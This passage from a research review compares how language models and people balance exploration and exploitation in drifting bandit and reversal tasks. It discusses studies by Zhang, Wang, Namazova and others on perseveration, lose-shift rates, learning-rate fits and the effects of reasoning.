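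People and models do differ, but it is less clear that people explore on purpose. In this example, the repeat bonus more than cancels the 4.4 points, so the typical person would still lean slightly towards staying. When Zhang and colleagues left the repeat bonus out of the rule, φ for people fell to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, while the models' values stayed clearly negative.

A negative φ doesn't show that an agent never explores on purpose either. UCB does so by design, yet its φ on this task was −10, about the same as the worst language model's. On a separate two-armed task with fixed rewards and ten-round games, its φ was +1.4. The negative φ is probably due to UCB and the Kalman filter measuring uncertainty differently. UCB counts pulls, so it rates a machine it tried 30 times and then left for 100 trials as well known. The Kalman filter allows for drift, so it rates the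 same machine as very uncertain, and UCB appears to be avoiding it.

DeepSeek-R1's score also changed sign, from +3.6 on the fixed task to −2.5 on the drifting one, whereas people scored about 1 on both. One explanation is that the reasoning models look for information but treat what they learned long ago as if it were still true. The agents' choices over the run fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent picked the machine with the highest estimated average. This rate stayed fairly steady for people, but for the language models it peaked around trial 50 and then fluctuated, as it did for UCB.

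For models that answer without reasoning, a strongly negative φ seems mostly to reflect simple repetition, because the machine with the least uncertainty is nearly always the one the agent has just been playing. In the *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"*, the rule without φ and ρ gives GPT-4o-mini's choices an average probability of about 0.36. Adding φ raises this to 0.94, while for people it raises the average only from 0.52 to 0.53.

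### Reversals between two planets

Wang and colleagues told the models that they were space explorers choosing between planets E and V, where each visit wins or loses 100 gold coins. The two planets' percentage chances of winning are 80-20, 50-50 or 20-80. These odds change once 7 of the last 10 choices match the currently better planet, or after 16 trials. During a 50-50 stretch, the planet that was worse before counts as the better one. On the fixed schedule, the three pairs of odds come in a constant order. On the random schedule, the next pair is one of the other two, with equal chances. The models had to answer with a single letter.

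| Agent and schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration length (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
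| People | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated a choice after more than 93% of wins. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models underuse negative feedback and adapt rigidly, and that a high total reward can hide this.

The perseveration column adds less evidence than it seems to, because much of the perseveration follows from the lose-shift rate. After a reversal the old arm fails 80% of the time, so an agent that switches after a share s of its failures and otherwise stays takes about 1/(0.8s) trials to leave that arm. This gives 2.5 trials for people, whose lose-shift rate is 0.50, and 5.3 for Gemini-3-Flash, whose rate is 0.235. Those figures are not far from the 2.9 and 7.2 that Wang and colleagues measured. The rest of the gap may come from the way they count perseveration, which, as explained earlier, can include correct choices when the same planet is best again.

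### What a coin would win

In each of the three sets, the two planets' chances of winning add up to 100%, so an agent that flips a coin on every trial wins half the time, or 125 of 250 trials on average. Three of the six totals are below this. The average of 200 coin-flipping runs would have a standard error of about 0.6 wins, so even GPT-5.2's 120 wins on the fixed schedule are too few to be explained by chance.

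An agent can do worse here than by choosing at random because the schedule depends on its choices. A stretch ends after 7 to 10 trials, depending on how one reads the rule, if the agent is on the better planet, but runs for the full 16 if it is on the worse one. An agent that never left its first planet would therefore win only about 100 to 115 trials, fewer than if the changes came at set times.

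DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than that on the fixed schedule. Choosing the worse planet loses an expected 60 coins, so the model's regret of 812 means about 13.5 wrong choices per stretch of at most 16. An agent stuck on one planet would be wrong in only half of the unequal stretches, so the model must have been switching so late that the new planet was about to stop being the better one. Its 84 wins are consistent with this, since that many wrong choices per stretch would give between 80 and 90 wins.

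All three models had lower regret on the random schedule, which Wang and colleagues find surprising because the models also perseverated longer. They suggest that the models respond to volatility by committing more firmly, but the schedule itself can explain most of the drop. On the fixed schedule, the better planet always changes from one unequal stretch to the next unequal one, whereas on the random schedule it stays the same about a quarter of the time, and an agent that stayed put is right from the first trial. That should lower regret by up to a quarter, and it fell by 21% for Gemini-3-Flash and 20% for GPT-5.2. It fell more for DeepSeek-V3.2, probably because the irregular order stopped that model from being late every time.

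### How often an agent should leave after a loss

On the random schedule, Gemini-3-Flash's lose-shift rate was less than half that of people, yet it lost less after changes and won about as often (136 against 137). This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' view of the human lose-shift rate of 0.50 as a standard that the models fail to meet.

The ideal learner described earlier leaves an arm after two failures in a row when swaps come every ten trials or so, which is about how often the odds change here. An agent following this rule on the planets task would leave after very roughly a third of its failures. People leave after half of theirs, which is too often by this standard, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 leave after a fifth to a quarter, which is not often enough. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's rate is far from a third.

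The fitted learning rates give a similar ranking. Wang and colleagues fitted a delta rule with separate rates for gains and losses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If an agent's estimate for one planet has climbed to 1 and the estimate for the other is 0, then after n losses in a row the first estimate is

−1 + 2(1 − a_loss)^n

At people's loss rate of 0.755, this falls below 0 after a single loss. It takes three losses at Gemini-3-Flash's rate of 0.26, six at GPT-5.2's rate of about 0.12, and more than twenty at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 0.03. The inverse temperature was about 1.3 for people and between 3.3 and 8.5 for the models, so people's choices also followed their estimates much more loosely.

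The details of these fits depend on the learning rule, as they did with people. In the version above, Gemini-3-Flash learns equally fast from gains and losses. When the rule also updates the planet the agent did not choose, Gemini appears to learn more than twice as fast from gains as from losses (0.37 against 0.14). Wang and colleagues attribute Gemini's rigidity to this extra updating, which they estimate at 0.85 for Gemini and 0.40 for people. In Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, however, simulations could not recover that parameter at all, so the explanation needs better support.

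The human row has a further weakness. Wang and colleagues did not run people on their task but used an earlier data set, citing Schaaf and colleagues, and they list it under neither schedule. Regret and wins depend heavily on the schedule, so the gap of 37 coins between people and Gemini-3-Flash doesn't show which of them adapts better. The gap does make it hard to claim that the model is clearly worse. Neither people nor models come close to the maximum. An agent that always knew the better planet would win roughly 160 to 175 trials, so people cover only a quarter to a third of the distance from random choice to perfect play.

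### Rigidity when nothing changes

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, an earlier paper by the same group, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two-armed bandits with fixed odds. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials under each of four settings for how randomly it picks its next word. The program accepted only one token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one.

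When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always chose planet X first and often stayed with it after an early reward. At the least random setting, the models chose the same arm on 80 or more of the 100 trials in at least 90% of runs, while people in an earlier study split their choices evenly. This did not reduce the models' rewards, because the arms were equally good, and they collected about 25 like everyone else.

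When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models changed arms after only 1% to 10% of failures at the least random setting. Their best totals were 73 to 74 rewards, compared with 75 for an agent that always chose X. Rarely switching is close to the best policy when the odds are fixed. The models also had an advantage because they tend to try X first, and X was the better arm. The study doesn't test the case where Y is better.

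*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An agent had to hand over a task 50 times to one of two other agents, one of which was better at it. Over 30 runs, the language models usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed. In many runs they stayed with the worse partner to the end, while UCB mostly ended up with the better one. Early commitment can therefore lower performance even when rewards don't change, and after a reversal, an agent that has committed to the better partner is left with the worse one.

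Making the output more random did not fix the rigidity. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched arms after half of its failures but also after a third of its rewards, and it collected only 50 rewards, as many as random choice would give. The paper attributes this result to invalid answers, but these were about 2% of the total and could account for only a reward or two. Zhang and colleagues also found no systematic shift in exploration on either the fixed or the drifting task when they varied this setting.

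The fits in the rigidity study gave low learning rates (0.09 to 0.33) and nearly deterministic choices. These estimates aren't very informative, because the researchers capped the inverse temperature at 5 and nearly all the estimates of it ended up at the cap. Gemini-3-Flash's later value of 7.4 would be about 15 if wins and losses were coded as 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. With a cap that low, the learning rate has to account for behavior that the inverse temperature should explain.

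### The answer format and what reasoning adds

The way a model is allowed to answer can affect its results as much as the choice of model. Telling Gemini-2.0-Flash to think out loud cut its regret on the drifting task from 3,686 to 1,504. Wang and colleagues tested three models from developers whose earlier models gained greatly from reasoning on that task, but they required each model to reply with only one letter. Their paper gives the randomness settings but does not say whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash could reason privately first. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran through the developer's ordinary chat interface, which Zhang and colleagues used for answers without built-in reasoning. Its poor results may be due more to having to answer immediately than to the limits of the model's ability.

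Wang and colleagues checked simpler features of the prompt and found that swapping the order of the two options or replacing E and V with other letters made little difference to how well the models learned. They left the effect of the story's wording for later work.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what reasoning improves, though their task is not a changing bandit. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the odd one. Presses earn nothing, so the researchers could score how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well it uses that evidence.

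In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, reasoning reduced the success lost through poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the success lost through poor evidence gathering by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's presses hardly depended on what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being the right one, given the evidence, compared with 80% when it used reasoning. Several reasoning models matched or beat the 50 human participants at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than the participants at choosing what to press.

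This resembles the drifting task, where reasoning brought regret down to the human level but φ stayed negative. The two weaknesses differ, though. The best policy with those buttons is to keep pressing the most likely one, so a model that gathers evidence badly presses too many different buttons. Models without reasoning tended to stay on one machine for too long on the drifting task.

Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, also tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models were best at choosing from given data, though they were often too slow or expensive for practical use. Giving cheaper models tools or summaries of the data helped considerably on problems of medium difficulty, but every model still did worse than a simple linear regression. Language models were useful for exploring when there were very many options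 with meaningful names, because they could suggest which ones to try. This ability does not help in a bandit with four unnamed machines.

Model size also matters, at least among small models. Austin and colleagues dropped two models with 8 billion parameters from their tests because the models explored too little, but one with 14 billion did about as well as one with 32 billion.

### A model trained on human choices

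The models discussed so far learned from general text. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, including reversal tasks. They proposed that researchers could use it in place of human participants to try out experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether it behaves like a human participant.

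Predicting a participant's next choice is different from producing a whole run of choices. Suppose someone changes arms exactly once in 100 trials. A rule that always predicts a repeat gets 98 of the 99 later choices right and misses only the switch. If the same rule generated its own choices, it would never change arms.

The reversal task had two arms with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped after trial 50. The largest Centaur model predicted choices better than the Llama model it was built from. When each model played the task 32 times, Centaur's reversal was weak and varied a lot between runs. In some runs it kept choosing the arm that had been better until the end, and in others it chose each arm about half the time throughout. The original Llama model reversed more clearly.

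The study can't show that Centaur fails to behave like people on this task, because its data for the task include no human choices. Namazova and colleagues generated the comparison data from a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2.5. A learner with those settings chooses the better arm only about 80% of the time even when its estimates are right, so a perfect copy would also have shown an incomplete reversal. Runs that never reverse are still hard to reconcile with the behavior of either people or the simulated learner.

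The other two tasks did use human data. In the first, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one, and Centaur did not reproduce this. The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, made considerably more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by dropping a correct one. It evidently learned from human choices which choice tends to come next, but learned much less about when people change their minds.

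### The newest models

Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these comparisons. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of the leading models on a changing bandit, so it is unclear whether the rigidity persists.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested people and language models on a text version of a related reversal task, which switches between two hidden contexts, each with fixed rules for which response to a stimulus is rewarded. The paper reports that people and models behaved alike around the switches. In any task that alternates between two fixed situations, though, a model may do well just by recognizing the one that has returned.

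*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tests the newest models covered here, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents could take a limited number of noisy measurements of candidates before picking one. In 78% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for two simple scripted rules. Opus 4.7 with reasoning used 69% of its measurements to retest candidates, compared with 24% to 38% for scripted strategies. If those habits carried over to a changing bandit, Gemini would abandon good arms after ordinary bad luck and Opus would be slow to try other arms. This is a guess, because the candidates' true values don't appear to change in this test.

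Other researchers have moved from bandits to tests of agents that use tools. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) borrows the idea behind the card-sorting test, and *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests exploration and adaptation in environments that evolve. These tests are closer to real use than a bandit, but more complex.

Run and Ding note that many studies of language-model agents report neither numerical rewards nor a comparison with an agent that has no memory, so success may come from following instructions well or from having seen a nearly identical problem. They want researchers to measure recovery after a change, compare ways of handling memory, and show when outdated information misleads the agent. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did not compare ways of handling memory, because their models always saw the complete history. Showing a model only its last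 20 trials would turn the prompt into a sliding window. If its regret then fell, the model had been giving old rewards too much weight, and if it rose, the model had been making good use of them.
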